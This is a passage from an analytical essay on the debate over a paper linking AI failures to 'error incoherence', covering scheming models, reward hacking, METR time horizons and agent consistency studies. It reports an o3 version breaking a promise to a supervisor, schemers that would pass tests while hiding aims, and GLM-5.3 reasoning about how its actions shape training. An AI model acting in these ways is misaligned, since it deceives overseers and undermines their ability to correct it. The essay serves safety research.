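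The argument also relies on an exact match. If we change the rule from 0.5m + 0.7 to 0.51m + 0.7, the slope settles at about 1.43 instead of 1.4. The new rule doesn't minimize the original loss exactly, but it still brings the slope close to the best value from any starting point. Many similar rules do the same, and together they don't have measure zero. A system that reliably gets close to the wrong outcome could do as much harm as one that reaches it exactly.

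One of the paper's co-authors accepted that nearly every interesting property has measure zero and said that this was the point, because developers have to work to get each of them. That is a fair reading, but it means the argument gives no more reason to expect trouble in making models optimize than in making them do what people intend.

### What an inconsistent failure is evidence of

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects most strongly to the word "incoherence". A model whose error consists of 0.001 of variance and 0.000001 of bias has an error-incoherence above 0.99, although it is rarely wrong. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. In ordinary English, we would hardly call the model incoherent or the program coherent.

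Another commenter added that the best strategy is sometimes to act at random. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies their moves, and a measure that treats one move as correct would count this skill as variance. The objection applies less to most of the published evaluations, where each question has one right answer or the software has to pass fixed tests.

A member of the research team agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The study doesn't measure how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. The team then revised its blog post and began using the term "error incoherence". A co-author apologized for writing the post hastily.

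A consistent error may come from a gap in knowledge rather than a wrong goal, as when a model always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found a consistent error in a poker-playing agent. In 218 decisions, the agent stated a plausible estimate of its chances and the correct rule, then announced a move that didn't follow from them. All but one of these moves were too cautious. The agent may have a goal of avoiding risk, or only a habit of calling or folding.

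Variation doesn't rule out a goal either. A model may give different answers for the same reason, or reach the same result in different ways. For the open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. Two refusals with the same aim can differ on this measure because they are worded differently.

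A commenter who defended the study gave a better reason to connect variance with goals. If training produces a very capable planner with the wrong objective, the planner should usually fail in the same direction, like the video game program that kept running to the right after the coin had moved. Failures that vary from one attempt to the next are therefore some evidence that training hasn't produced such a planner. But the commenter thought the published results were extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

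Schemers are a difficult case for the measure. The critique objects that the study rules them out by assumption. A co-author replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want. That would be true once the schemer acted on its aim, but one that answers every test question correctly makes no errors to split into bias and variance. If it makes some honest mistakes, those could be any mixture of the two.

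The study also leaves out most of what can go wrong when developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was small in their tasks, but they expect it to dominate where developers specify rewards badly. The late version of o3 that broke its promise to a supervisor is a possible example. If it broke the promise in 87 percent of attempts at a single test, its error-incoherence there would be only 0.13. The study therefore gives no reason to worry less about reward-seeking, and Hägele and colleagues recommend more research on reward hacking.

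### Longer tasks

Critics also found it strange to predict incoherent AI when laboratories are working hard to make models carry out long tasks. A co-author replied that laboratories try to reduce the total error and do little to influence how that error divides into bias and variance. Both can be right, because a model may succeed at much longer tasks while its remaining failures are still inconsistent.

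AI models have improved quickly at long tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March, Cotra (2026) estimated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

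The exact figures are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours. But the doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the rapid growth is much more certain than the present level.

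A model that completes a day's work has to keep many steps directed at one result, which is coherence in the ordinary sense. This is strong evidence that language models can act like optimizers over long periods, but we can infer little from it about error-incoherence. At a model's time horizon, half of its attempts succeed. The model might succeed half the time on every task, like Model B, which has an error-incoherence of 0.5, or it might always complete half the tasks and never complete the others, like Model A, which scores 0.

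Success on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Looking for the goal itself

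Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Hot Mess study on newer models, but other researchers have looked at how agents vary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied in the details they gave each tool. Consistency in the choice of tools was correlated with success, while variation in the details made no significant difference. A measure that treats all variation alike would not separate these two kinds.

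*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) looked for contradictions within a single run, which are closer to what people usually mean by incoherence. Among agents that failed, 0.43 percent of those with the least dense reasoning contradicted themselves, compared with 1.89 percent of those with the densest. This fits the Hot Mess result on reasoning length, but the correlation was very weak, and more reasoning gives an agent more chances to contradict itself.

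A more direct test for a goal would change the circumstances and check whether the outcome stays the same, as when a driver reaches the airport despite a closed street. Hägele and colleagues mostly repeated the same questions with different random choices or different examples in the prompt. An experimenter could instead block a model's usual route to a result, or change which result serves a suspected goal. Apollo Research and OpenAI did the latter when they reversed what models believed about the grader. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness could help compare the results with several candidate goals.

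The timing of such tests also matters, because a model may behave differently when it expects its behaviour to influence training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes something like this, noticed while reading transcripts at Apollo Research. The model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely in future models, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tasks didn't mention training.

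A deceptively aligned model, like the robot on the grid, would need this kind of reasoning to protect its goals. In the published examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. The finding therefore shows that a current model can reason about its own training, but not that it has a hidden goal or would pursue one consistently. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit came from reasoning about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning.

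Because the reasoning appears only occasionally, much of its effect would count as variance in a study of repeated attempts. But if one such attempt changed what training reinforced, it could affect every later attempt. Højmark and Newman want evaluators to look for this reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, because they consider it most worrying during training.
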